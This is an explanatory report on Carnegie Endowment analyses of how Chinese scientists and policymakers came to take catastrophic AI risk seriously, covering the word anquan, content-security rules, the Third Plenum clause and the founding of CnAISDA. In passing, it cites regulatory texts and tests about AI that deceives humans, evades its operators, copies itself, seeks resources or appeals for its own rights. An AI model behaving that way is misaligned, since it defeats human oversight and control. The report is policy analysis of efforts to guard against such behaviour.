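# Carnegie Endowment analyses of how Chinese thinking on AI safety changed

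## Background: the authors, the word anquan and how experts reach Chinese policymakers

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace is a think tank in Washington whose researchers have studied Chinese AI policy for several years. In two analyses, they examined whether China's scientists and leaders share the fear, widespread among leading Western AI researchers, that future AI systems could cause a catastrophe, such as by escaping human control or helping someone build a weapon. Matt Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, argued that this fear had taken hold among elite Chinese scientists and had begun to reach the country's top policy circles. Scott Singer, Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, traced how some of those scientists and advisers created the China AI Safety and Development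 Association (CnAISDA), China's self-described counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes.

Until about 2023, outsiders could not tell whether China cared about the risks of AI, though some thought they knew. *The State of AI Safety in China*, a podcast from the Carnegie Council (a separate body from the Endowment), featured Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that convenes discussions on AI safety. Ng recalled that influential voices in 2023 saw AI as a zero-sum contest and argued that China did not care about the risks or was unlikely to act on them.

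The answer matters because China is the main rival of the United States in advanced AI, and a dangerous system built in either country could harm both. It also affects whether Americans think they can slow down. In *How China Thinks About AI*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) described an argument he often hears, that America must slow down but can't unless China does, and that China won't, so America can't. The argument depends on the claim about China, and Thompson found that many people who rely on that claim admit they are not experts on the country. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) argued that leaders who know nothing about the other side's testing and safeguards will "assume the worst", that their rival has dropped safety in order to win. The question had become urgent by the autumn of 2026 because the heads of leading American AI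 companies had called for "pacing", a deliberate slowing of the most advanced development so that safety work can catch up. Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang (2026) observed in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* that much of the debate that followed in Washington and Silicon Valley was about competition with China.

AI scientists disagree about whether the catastrophes are likely. Sheehan's 2024 article covers what people in China believe and what they do about it, and leaves that dispute aside.

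### Who wrote what

Sheehan is the sole author of the August 2024 article. Singer, Elmgren and Guest wrote the June 2025 paper, and Sheehan is one of six people they thank for comments on drafts. Singer is a Carnegie fellow. Elmgren has worked with the RAND Corporation, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and OpenAI. Guest works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Elmgren and Guest had already published *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a 2024 IAPS survey of Chinese organisations doing similar work to the British and American AI safety institutes.

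Sheehan and Singer wrote two other pieces together. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) is a history of Chinese AI policy since 2017. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) examines a Chinese standards roadmap. Carnegie takes no institutional position on public policy, so the conclusions are the named authors' own.

The two men direct Carnegie's China AI Initiative, which Carnegie says draws on Chinese-language sources, fieldwork and data. The 2024 article rests mostly on public research papers, speeches, joint statements and Chinese Communist Party (CCP) documents. For the 2025 paper, Singer and colleagues conducted dozens of interviews and surveyed hundreds of Chinese media reports and CCP documents. Singer also convenes unofficial dialogues between American and Chinese AI experts, and Sheehan spoke at the 2024 World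 AI Conference in Shanghai. Such contacts provide information that documents don't contain, but they probably also bias the analyses somewhat, since the Chinese experts who talk to foreign researchers tend to be internationally connected, and concern about catastrophic risk is strong in that group.

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word anquan (安全) can mean either safety or security. English speakers tend to use "safety" for protection against accidents and "security" for protection against deliberate attack. In Chinese, the distinction depends on context, which is often unclear in discussions of AI. Anquan may refer to keeping a model under human control, protecting a server from hackers, or preventing a model from giving an answer about Taiwan that the censors would not allow.

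In February 2024, a Chinese standards committee known as TC260 issued detailed requirements for companies that offer generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content. The committee's own English title begins "Basic security requirements". CSET's translators rendered the same Chinese characters as TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), because they judged that the committee was mainly concerned with accidents and unforeseen problems, and less with sabotage. An English reader would take the first title for a cybersecurity checklist, but might take the second for a sign that China was regulating the risks that worry Western AI safety researchers.

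In a 2018 speech, Xi Jinping, China's president and the head of the CCP, said that China must ensure AI is anquan, reliable and controllable. If anquan means "safe" here, "controllable" seems to mean that humans stay in charge of the machine, but if it means "secure", the sentence is about a state that wants command of a strategic technology. Sheehan judged that the second reading fitted how senior leaders had used the phrase for years.

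The "algorithm anquan self-assessment report", which developers must file with the government, could also be a safety report or a security report. In the 2024 article, Sheehan writes "safety/security" wherever the meaning is open and chooses one word only where the context makes it clear. This choice affects the article's most important piece of evidence, the July 2024 Third Plenum decision. The decision, a CCP policy blueprint, called for a system to oversee AI anquan.

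In *How China Thinks About AI Safety*, an interview with the researcher Alex Colville (2024), Sheehan said that when the CCP spoke of AI anquan in the past, it mostly meant ideological security, political stability and control of content. He said some official uses had come closer to the Western sense only in the preceding year. The following summer, Colville warned in a piece for the China Media Project (2025), which studies Chinese media and political language, that Western researchers were inferring too much agreement from a shared vocabulary, and pointed to what Chinese regulators make companies test.

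### What the early rules tested

Those tests mainly concern content security, which means keeping AI output within China's political and social information controls. A model could fail them over its answers on Taiwan, for example. Frontier AI safety aims to prevent catastrophic harm from the most advanced systems, and a typical test checks whether a model can help to discover new pathogens or can evade its human operator. A model could pass either kind of test and fail the other. It could refuse every question about Tiananmen, for instance, and still give dangerous help to someone planning a poisoning.

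China's first three major AI regulations grew out of concern about content. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator, led all three. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) examined their origins.

- **Recommendation algorithms (2021).** The CCP had turned on the news apps of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, in 2017, because algorithms and not editors decided what each user saw. The resulting rules tell platforms to "actively transmit positive energy" and to intervene by hand in lists of trending topics. They also limit price discrimination and protect workers whose schedules an algorithm sets.
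- **Deepfakes (2022).** Rules on "deep synthesis", the official term for synthetic media, require conspicuous labels on content that might mislead the public, and real-name registration for users. Output must "adhere to the correct political direction". The CAC finished them five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.
- **Generative AI (2023).** A draft in April demanded that training data and output be "true and accurate", which no developer of language models could guarantee. The final version in July was much looser.

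Developers covered by these rules had to register their algorithms with the government and complete safety/security evaluations. According to Sheehan's 2024 article, the early evaluations were meant to stop content that was politically sensitive or that infringed citizens' economic and social rights, and extreme risks were a marginal concern.

The TC260 requirements of 2024 list 31 risks, 29 of which belong to what the committee calls "illegal and unhealthy information". Developers may not train on a source if more than 5 percent of its material falls under that heading. The committee also defines a pass rate for sampled material as the percentage of samples that contain none of the 31 risks. In the only provision on catastrophic risk, TC260 tells companies to watch for long-term dangers, including AI that can deceive humans, copy and modify itself, or help with malware and biological or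 chemical weapons. The provision sets no threshold comparable to the 5 percent rule, and it did not appear in the first draft of the national standard that followed in May 2024.

The final version of the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* standard (2025) has been in force since November 2025. It requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, updated monthly, and lists violations of "core socialist values" first among its risks, as Colville reported. Colville also asked three Chinese chatbots an innocuous question in English, requesting exchange programmes on Uyghur cultural preservation. Models from DeepSeek and Zhipu AI named none and said the government was working hard to preserve ethnic cultures. Alibaba's model suggested some, including official initiatives.

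This is good evidence of the regulators' priorities but weaker evidence of what they could do later, because they can use the same system to test for other things. In a 2023 paper, Sheehan called the algorithm registry "regulatory scaffolding", a tool that officials can reuse for new purposes. Sheehan wrote that by 2026 they had applied their rule-making tools to companion chatbots and begun applying them to AI agents. Officials could use the same filing system to test whether models help with biological weapons, if the leadership wanted such a test.

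### From professors to ministries

Sheehan's 2023 paper describes how China makes AI rules as a "policy funnel" with four layers. In the first, a change in the world, such as the arrival of ChatGPT, creates a problem. In the second, Xi's priorities and CCP ideology determine what sort of problem it is and rule out some answers. In the third, the "world of ideas", scholars, think tanks, AI scientists, journalists and company lobbyists argue about remedies. In the fourth, ministries and Party bodies write the regulation. Ideas move back and forth between the layers, and for the early AI rules most of the activity took place in the last two.

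Sheehan found no state media reports crediting Xi with directing China's AI regulation up to 2023, and none of the uncompromising treatment of trade-offs that usually marks his involvement. Many provisions traced back to academics and think tanks. This conflicts with a common belief that Xi decides everything important, though he has intervened closely in other fields, from private tutoring to the "zero COVID" lockdowns. Xi set the direction, and nobody would propose a rule that contradicted his stated wishes. Within those limits the debate was fairly open, perhaps because the subject was technical and new enough that ministries had few entrenched interests to defend.

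The CAC, the central body in this process, brought its concerns to the CCP's Central Committee. Once the Committee approved an issue for regulation, the CAC drafted the text, often with experts attached to other ministries. Two influential sources of expertise were the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, and Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, led by Xue Lan, who also advises the State Council, roughly China's cabinet. The protections for delivery workers in the 2021 rules are an example of how experts influenced regulation. Academics and journalists documented dangerous working conditions, the public was angry, and regulators added the protections to a measure that had begun as an effort to control the news.

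Scientists can also speak directly to China's top leaders. The Politburo, the CCP's small leading body, holds "collective study sessions" where an expert lectures its members. The computer scientist Gao Wen led one on AI in 2018.

Professors have a stronger position in China's policy debate than they do in the United States, where technology executives often dominate. According to Sheehan, Chinese business leaders are less eager and less able than their American counterparts to shape public argument, while academics fill the government's advisory bodies. Singer and colleagues call academics "main conduits for policy ideas" and note that university presidents are generally CCP officials, which keeps research priorities in line with national goals. One possible reason for the executives' reticence is that Xi halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, an Alibaba affiliate, after Alibaba's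 founder, Jack Ma, criticised the government in 2020.

Companies do influence policy, but mostly less publicly. The technology company Tencent popularised "deep synthesis" as a replacement for the politically toxic "deepfakes", and the term ended up in the regulation. Baidu, another large technology company, lobbied privately against the 2023 draft on generative AI. Soon after DeepSeek's R1 model impressed people around the world in January 2025, the company's chief executive met both Xi and the premier. The professors' advantage over companies may therefore be shrinking.

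The 2023 draft is also the clearest case of experts changing a rule. Singer and Sheehan recount that scholars held roundtables and published proposed amendments, many of which made it into the final text. But the scholars wanted looser rules, which suited the leadership. Economic growth had fallen to 3.1 percent in 2022, youth unemployment reached 21.3 percent the following June, and ChatGPT had shown that Chinese companies were behind. One leading scholar, Zhang Linghan, titled an analysis of the softened rules with a phrase common in CCP circles: "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." The scholars' success is weak evidence of whether experts could win costly precautions against a future catastrophe, which are harder to argue for.

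Outsiders also cannot observe experts advising Chinese leaders. Asked in 2024 what top leaders understood about AI, Sheehan told Colville that "we don't really know". Outsiders can see whom the leaders honour and consult, and whether official language starts to resemble what those people have been saying. Every claim about the influence of policy entrepreneurs, people who use expertise and connections to get an idea adopted as policy, therefore relies on inference.

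### What an AI safety institute is

The policy entrepreneurs in the 2025 paper wanted an institution and could draw on foreign examples of AI safety institutes (AISIs), which are government-backed bodies responsible for reducing AI risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, at an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. Both institutes set out to test advanced models for dangerous capabilities, particularly in biology and cyberattack. One early question for the British institute was whether a language model makes it easier for a novice to carry out a cyberattack.

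The institutes also dealt with their counterparts abroad and did research, for instance on "safety cases". These are structured arguments in which a developer explains why a system is unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. The British institute started with an annual budget of £50 million and grew to more than 100 full-time staff. The institutes' main job, however, was testing, which requires technical staff and access to the companies' models. An organisation that only attends international meetings would not be doing that job, even if it had the same name.

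Later institutes varied more, and some concentrated on present harms such as bias and privacy violations. The founding institutes also changed their names. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and Britain's is now the AI Security Institute. The British change of emphasis from "safety" to "security" is clear in English but is lost in the word anquan, which means both.

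## The 2024 article: from scientists' warnings to a Party document

Sheehan dated the first signs of Chinese concern about catastrophic AI risk to around 2020, when a few prominent computer scientists and policy advisers began to discuss it in public. The 2024 article traces this concern from those scientists towards the CCP leadership, though there is less evidence closer to the top.

### The scientists

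The earliest example is *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2021 paper by Liu, Zhang and colleagues on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. They traced the danger to uninterpretable models, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and machines with their own consciousness that people could not control. They proposed ways to assess an AGI's abilities, motives and behaviour, and considered an "intelligence explosion", in which a system keeps improving itself until it far surpasses human intelligence. They wrote that without sufficient countermeasures, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic".

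Western researchers had already made this argument many times. Sheehan singled out the paper because of the last of its seven authors, Gao Wen. Gao was a dean at Peking University, directed a major AI laboratory, and sat on several government advisory bodies. As of 2024, he was the only scientist who had led a Politburo study session on AI. Zheng Nanning led another in 2025, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. But Gao's session took place in 2018, three years before the paper. Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, interprets that session as being about AI breakthroughs as a source of national power. The session therefore shows that the leaders were willing to listen to Gao on AI, but it doesn't show that they heard the paper's warning.

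The paper did have an official sponsor, since it came out of a Chinese Academy of Engineering consulting project on AI anquan and "independent controllability", a phrase that usually refers to China's freedom from foreign technology. It was weak as research. Logogram's newsletter essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* credits it as one of the earliest substantial Chinese discussions of AGI but finds much of it confused. For example, Liu and colleagues called evolutionary algorithms a feasible way to give an AGI human values, then wrote in the next paragraph that this would be extremely difficult.

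Andrew Yao's warnings are stronger evidence. Yao spent thirty years at leading universities in the United States, where he won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. He moved back to China in 2004 to become a dean at Tsinghua University and set up the "Yao Class", a very selective programme whose graduates have founded leading AI start-ups. He began mentioning AI safety in talks around 2020, and did so more often and more urgently in 2023. Singer and colleagues report that at the 2024 World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai, he compared AI to a new species far more powerful than humans and said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".

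Xi sent Yao a public letter that year, praising his scientific work and his two decades in China. The letter is good evidence of Yao's standing, but it doesn't show that Xi agrees with him about extinction. Sheehan told Colville that the evidence that Yao's message had reached the higher levels of government was circumstantial.

Yao made his best-known warnings jointly with others. In October 2023, he, fellow Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and others co-wrote "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", which later appeared in the journal *Science*. They warned that unchecked AI progress could end in "the marginalization or extinction of humanity", and called on big technology companies to devote a third of their AI research budgets to safety. Xue Lan, the Tsinghua scholar who advises the State Council, was also a co-author.

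Shortly afterwards, Yao and three other Chinese computer scientists went to Oxford for the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between senior Chinese and Western scientists that Yao helps to convene. A second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, produced a list of red lines for AI developers. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of the start-up Zhipu AI, signed it, so the concern had at least some support in industry. However, the same few people keep signing these statements, and signing doesn't commit them to much.

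The evidence on whether the scientists meant their warnings is mixed. Chinese experts rarely contradict the CCP in public, but according to Logogram's essay, they have considerable freedom on subjects where the leadership has not settled its view. Some may talk about AI safety mainly to look far-sighted, which is more likely when their interest is recent and shallow. They are less likely to be trying to fool foreigners, because many of the speeches were in Chinese, for Chinese audiences, and not promoted abroad. Huang Tiejun, a co-author of the 2021 paper, had been writing about machines that surpass the human brain since 2015. He also signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Yet the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which he chairs, has not been a major producer of safety research.

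The scientists also disagreed about how urgent the problem was. At WAIC in 2024, Gao described AGI as a distant possibility, while Yao and Zhou Bowen, the head of the state-affiliated Shanghai AI Lab, argued that researchers urgently needed to shift effort towards safety. Gao's view is compatible with the 2021 paper, since AGI could be a long way off and still be catastrophic without safeguards. But an official who heard both views could reasonably conclude that there was no hurry.

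### How far the scientists stand for China

Research is stronger evidence than speeches because it takes money and work. Sheehan found that Chinese scientists were publishing more on the safety of frontier models, including alignment (getting a system to do what people intend), and often built on Western work. Singer and colleagues mention SALAD-Bench, a set of tests that covers whether a language model will help with cyberattacks or chemical, biological and nuclear threats.

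Universities produced much of this work, and Shanghai AI Lab was also prolific. China's leading AI companies build the models that would need the safeguards, but they published relatively little, unlike their American counterparts. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, noted that the Chinese state had yet to invest heavily in safety research through national science grants or pilot programmes.

Corvino and Li mainly studied opinion among students at Tsinghua and Peking University, China's two most prestigious universities. From 18 to 20 April 2024 they collected 1,028 valid responses, about half from each university, through online forums open only to current students. Seven of the nine questions asked students to rate their agreement, worry or support. In the table, the remaining students were neutral or uncertain.

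| Question | Yes or agree (%) | No or disagree (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Support a worldwide pause of at least six months on large-scale AI? | 35.2 | 43.3 |
| Will AI do more good than harm for society? | 80 | 7.5 |
| Do you worry about AI's effects on your daily life? | 31.2 | 49.1 |
| Should the Chinese government regulate AI? | 85.3 | 6.0 |
| Will AI be developed safely without US–China cooperation? | 25.7 | 60.7 |
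| Could AI eventually threaten the human race? | 17.3 | 63.7 |
| Will AI one day be more intelligent than humans? | 50 | 32.6 |

The other two questions asked students to rank risks. They put misaligned AI last among possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. Surveillance and loss of privacy ranked first among the AI risks that concerned them most. Existential risk received the second-most first-choice votes, which is surprising given how few students thought AI could threaten humanity. The answers evidently depend a good deal on how the questions were worded.

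Most students at Yao's university and its main rival probably did not share his fear. Americans in a similar poll also ranked AI last among causes of extinction. But Americans were more supportive of a pause, with 51 to 61 percent in favor in polls from 2023. Those polls were taken a year before the Chinese survey, soon after the open letter had put the idea in the news.

Corvino and Li warn against extending the results to the wider population. They had to ask about "frontier AI" because "transformative AI" has no natural Chinese equivalent. Giving their WeChat IDs to collect a small payment may have made students less frank, especially about regulation and cooperation with the United States, where the popular answers matched the government's preferences. The 85.3 percent figure for regulation is therefore weaker evidence of students' views than it looks. I expect less distortion in the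 answers about extinction, because that question was less political.

The survey is a reason to think "China" is too broad a word for the title of Sheehan's article, but it doesn't weaken the argument much, because Sheehan was writing about elite scientists and policymakers. Yao and Xue can advise ministries whether or not their students agree with them.

### From a ministry's norms to Xi's initiative

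The best sign that the scientists' concern had spread into government is that a phrase about human control moved up to higher levels. In September 2021, the Ministry of Science and Technology's AI governance expert committee, chaired by Xue, issued six ethical norms, one of which included a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control". This wording is plainly about humans controlling machines, unlike the leaders' older and vaguer call for "controllable" AI. It had little force because the norms were non-binding guidance from a single ministry.

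Two years later, in October 2023, Xi introduced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of China's principles for international AI governance. It contained almost the same words, which Sheehan took to mean that the top leadership had endorsed the principle. Xue's committee is a plausible source for the wording, though nobody has documented how it got into the initiative. The initiative was also diplomacy addressed to other countries, and it did not require Chinese companies to test anything.

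A few weeks later, Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology and a former AI researcher, attended the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. China, the United States, the European Union and 26 other parties signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Sheehan cautioned that China had good reason to sign even if its leaders thought the danger was exaggerated. The declaration placed no new requirements on its signatories, and Chinese officials had repeatedly said they feared exclusion from international rule-making.

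### One clause in the Third Plenum decision

A domestic document is better evidence, because the CCP writes it to direct its own officials. In July 2024, the Third Plenum, a meeting of top CCP leaders held about once every five years, adopted the CCP Central Committee's *中共中央关于进一步全面深化改革 推进中国式现代化的决定* (2024), a decision on reform and modernisation. ChinaTalk's *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum* describes it as a 50-page document with 300 reform measures due by 2029. The decision covers AI safety in half a sentence.

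In the official English version, the leadership promises to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan's more literal translation is "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system". The literal version sounds more like a plan to regulate, whereas "oversight" could mean little more than monitoring. Both versions translate anquan as "safety", but the word can also mean "security". Interpret: China's *100 Questions for Study and Guidance*, a translation of a Party study guide to the decision, translates the same Chinese phrase as "a regulatory system for AI safety" in a heading and "an AI security regulatory system" just below it.

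Because the wording is ambiguous, Sheehan looked at where the clause appears in the document. It is in the chapter on national security, in an item on public security that starts with major emergencies and disaster relief, followed by workplace accidents, food and drug safety, biological risks, and then cybersecurity and AI. Online content is covered in a separate item in the chapter on culture, where the leadership calls for better mechanisms for "developing and managing generative artificial intelligence" alongside the management of public opinion. Sheehan concluded that the clause referred to large-scale threats to public safety, comparable to industrial disasters or epidemics, and said "with confidence" that it did not refer to content.

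That reading of the text seems right, but it doesn't show that the drafters were worried about loss of control. The AI clause shares its sentence with cybersecurity, so they could have been thinking about hackers. Regulators also didn't keep content and safety separate for long. In September 2024 TC260, the standards committee, published a non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework. The China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) treats it as an early indication of what the promised system might look like. The framework includes the possibility that AI will acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control, but only at the end of a long list of risks that also covers crime, leaked state secrets, misinformation and foreign interference with AI supply chains. It also includes "ideological security".

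The official study guide, from publishers under the CCP's propaganda and personnel departments, explains the clause by saying that AI may change employment, infringe privacy, and challenge law, ethics and "the norms of international relations". It does not mention AI escaping control, although it does refer to risks that are hard to foresee and rejects growth at the expense of safety. It also says that China needs a regulatory system to participate in and lead the global governance of AI. This diplomatic reason supports Sheehan's suspicion about Bletchley and suggests that the same motive influenced domestic policy.

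An op-ed in the *People's Daily*, the Central Committee's newspaper, came closer to Western concerns by calling for research into "frontier safety technology" and for the "safety and controllability of general-purpose large models". Sheehan gave this some weight and did not mention who wrote it. Singer and colleagues later identified the author as a senior government official in the eastern province of Jiangsu. Publication in the *People's Daily* shows that the argument was politically acceptable, and perhaps welcome. But a provincial official doesn't draft the Central Committee's decisions and has no special authority to explain them, so the op-ed is better evidence of how one official understood the clause, or hoped others would understand it, than of what the Committee meant.

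Zhuang Rongwen, the head of the Cyberspace Administration of China, was closer to the centre of power, and his agency had written most of the country's AI rules. He discussed the plenum in an interview with the state news agency Xinhua on 12 August. In the summary by AI Safety in China, his plans for AI began with stronger Chinese models and computing power, followed by applications across the economy and then maintaining safety/security "bottom lines".

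### Some traction at the top

Sheehan's conclusion was more modest than the words "Changing—Quickly" in the article's title might suggest. Concern about AI safety had built up among elite scientists and appeared to be "gaining some traction" in top policy circles. The leadership seemed to be planning some kind of action, but it was unclear which risks it had in mind or what it would do about them. Sheehan also judged that China's leaders were at least as worried about falling further behind the United States in advanced AI. I think the evidence supports these conclusions but not much more.

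He also did not expect shared concern to produce a treaty. He considered binding international agreements on frontier AI "a long shot", because the United States and China distrusted each other and each wanted to develop the technology first. He saw more room for narrow technical cooperation, and pointed to the Cold War, when the United States shared technology with the Soviet Union to prevent accidental nuclear detonations. AI had no equivalent technology that the two countries could share, but they would at least need to recognise a common threat before they could start cooperating.

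Sheehan suggested watching institutions to judge how serious the leadership was about AI safety. One sign would be the government requiring developers to pass tests for dangerous capabilities, which several Chinese laboratories already ran on models. A stronger sign would be a Chinese equivalent of the British and American AI safety institutes. Its mission, leadership and powers would give some indication of the government's priorities. As of August 2024, the government had said nothing officially about creating one. Influential figures were rumoured to be lobbying for it, but several parts of the state were competing to lead on AI, and any new body would need their agreement.

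## The 2025 paper: how a Chinese counterpart to the AI safety institutes was built

China launched CnAISDA in Paris in February 2025, less than six months after Sheehan suggested watching for a Chinese AI safety institute. Singer and colleagues published their account of it that June and, much as Sheehan had proposed, treated it as evidence of how seriously the government took catastrophic risk. The evidence was mixed, because the government had backed CnAISDA but had apparently given it no power over Chinese AI companies.

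Readers can check only part of the account. The speeches, websites and launch document are public, but the dozens of interviews are anonymous, and the text doesn't say how many interviewees were officials or belonged to CnAISDA. For the second half of 2024, when rival groups were competing to become the Chinese institute, Singer and colleagues report "rumors" and apparent bids without saying who was behind most of them. Anonymity is understandable, since Chinese experts may take a risk when they speak frankly to foreigners, but it leaves readers with little evidence for judging the paper's most important inference, about why the government agreed.

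### From a panel in Beijing to a launch in Paris

The British and American AI safety institutes announced in November 2023 gave Chinese scientists who feared catastrophic risks a model. The first public sign that they wanted to copy it came in June 2024, at the annual conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a government-backed research institute. Several Chinese panellists there were enthusiastic about a possible Chinese institute when they replied to comments by Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who campaigns on AI risk. Some people took the Third Plenum decision in July as a sign that the leadership might make frontier AI safety a priority, though the decision did not mention an institute.

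Several groups then seem to have tried to become the official institute. New organisations opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites appeared purporting to represent a Chinese institute. One site, first archived in September 2024, used the Chinese name that CnAISDA later took but listed no people or organisations, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), an analysis from a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy.

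Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who works on brain-inspired AI, took part in several of these efforts. He served on a United Nations advisory body on AI and warned the Security Council in 2023 that advanced AI might cause human extinction. In June 2024 he announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network". In a speech at the United Nations that September, he showed a slide that presented a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" as roughly equivalent to an AI safety institute. That name is a literal translation of CnAISDA's eventual Chinese name, so somebody had probably decided on a network by then, five months before the launch. Zeng later led the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which does similar work for the city.

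In November 2024, the US Commerce Department convened the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. China was not among the ten founding members, though individual Chinese experts attended some sessions. DigiChina reported three private theories about China's absence. Chinese ministries might have been too slow to agree on an institute, the organisers might have wanted only like-minded countries, or Chinese officials might have feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then not being invited. The lack of an institute was at least part of what kept China out, so advocates of a Chinese institute could make a practical case to officials who did not fear human extinction.

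CnAISDA finally appeared on 11 February 2025, at an official side event of the Paris AI Action Summit. Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing led China's delegation as Xi's special envoy, but an attendee recalled in Geopolitechs' *notes from the paris ai action summit* that the delegation kept a low profile.

Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, publicly championed the new body. She leads a Tsinghua centre that has long held talks with American think tanks on AI and national security. In 2019 she led the drafting of a set of AI principles, including that AI should be safe/secure and controllable. She announced in Paris and in the *South China Morning Post* that CnAISDA was China's version of an AI safety institute, though CnAISDA's website did not mention her.

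### What the founders asked for

At the launch, the founders circulated six proposals for international cooperation. They wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for AI governance, and the safety institutes to discuss common risks and share good practice alongside it. They also called for joint work against the use of AI by terrorists and organised criminals, more spending on safety research, shared standards, and help for poorer countries.

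The founders' most striking proposal in the English version was a call for scientific consensus on red lines and for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks. A threshold is a level of danger, fixed in advance, that triggers a response. Neither version commits anyone to anything, and the Chinese one is vaguer. It includes the red lines but proposes only giving early warning of such systems, with no mention of thresholds.

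The founders also wanted the world to be able to "curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models". This is hard to reconcile with open-source release, because anyone can download the model and nobody can recall the copies. Chinese companies are among the leading developers of open-source models. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed warnings alongside Yao, has argued that publishing increasingly powerful models could be catastrophic. Fu disputed this in her article, accepting that open models may be easier to misuse but arguing that their transparency makes problems easier to find. The people behind CnAISDA thus shared much of the Western scientists' fear, but their main spokesperson sided with Chinese companies on the issue where precaution would cost those companies most.

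### A network centred on Tsinghua

CnAISDA has eight members:

- Tsinghua University and Peking University
- BAAI and the Shanghai AI Lab
- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which helped to organise the Paris event
- the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, where Zeng works
- two bodies under the industry ministry: the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT)

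Most of CnAISDA's members were obvious choices. In their 2024 survey for IAPS, Elmgren and Guest had identified five promising Chinese counterparts to the foreign institutes. Four became part of CnAISDA, if Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) counts as part of the university. The fifth, the standards committee TC260, did not. Zeng's Beijing institute was not a member either, although CnAISDA's website listed Zeng as one of its experts.

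Unlike the others involved, CCID has done little work on AI, but it coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the national semiconductor association. Singer and colleagues suggested it might be there to provide administrative support, or to represent industrial development among so many safety specialists.

Tsinghua is the centre of the network and supplied its address and telephone number. Xue Lan, the State Council adviser who runs I-AIIG, was one of the network's main figures. He had led the writing of a 2024 paper in which several Chinese institutions described AI safety as a global public good, an idea officials can endorse without accepting any particular forecast of disaster. Xue has also spoken about disaster directly. In April 2026 he joined American scholars on Capitol Hill at a public meeting on existential risk chaired by Senator Bernie Sanders, which I-AIIG describes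 in *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026).

Singer and colleagues found no dedicated staff, research teams or budget at CnAISDA. Its website was only in English, which is odd for an organisation that expects to deal with Chinese companies. CnAISDA had nothing like the British institute's testing staff or £50 million a year. It was set up to represent China abroad and advise the government, and showed few signs of taking on testing.

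Some of CnAISDA's members tested models. CAICT's "Fangsheng" platform, for example, checks output for gender bias, violence and offences against "public order and morality". One of its benchmarks apparently also checks whether a model appeals for rights of its own, which is closer to the concern about loss of control. But CnAISDA itself had no testing programme that companies could be required to submit models to.

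The network structure is weak evidence of a lack of interest in AI safety, because Canada, France and India also divided the job among existing organisations. CnAISDA's founders said more about catastrophe than some of their foreign counterparts. France and India, for example, did not mention that advanced AI might be hard to control when they announced their institutes in January 2025. The network also let the government include many of the parts of the state that, as Sheehan had noted, wanted to lead on AI safety, without choosing one of them as the leader.

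### The name and the official status

CnAISDA's English name puts "safety" before "development", while its Chinese name puts development first. Singer and colleagues suggested that the organisers wanted to stress safety to foreigners and keep development as the priority at home. That is plausible, but the Chinese order may need no special explanation, because China's 2023 rules on generative AI already called for equal emphasis on development and safety/security, and balancing the two is one of Xi's main themes. The English order also varied. The day after the launch, the organisers' own report, I-AIIG's *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), put development first.

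The organisers may have chosen "Association" to avoid confusion with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The Chinese word means "network", and Fu used "Network" in her article.

The body's official status was also unclear. Five days before the launch, DigiChina found "no clear indication" that CnAISDA was a formal government office, though some of its members sat under ministries and the state supervised all of them. Singer and colleagues went further, calling its leaders' claims of government support credible and guessing that the support might have come from the National Development and Reform Commission, the powerful economic planning agency. The two accounts are compatible, since the government can support a body without making it part of the state. But DigiChina's caution is useful because foreign institutes dealing with CnAISDA might otherwise assume it can make commitments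 for Beijing.

### A victory, and a seat at the table

Singer and colleagues called CnAISDA "a significant victory" for the people who had spent years warning of catastrophe, because it gave them a formal platform and more political influence. But they thought the government had backed it mainly to take part in global discussions, and wrote that it gave the CCP's leaders a "passport" to conversations about what might be the most important technology of the century.

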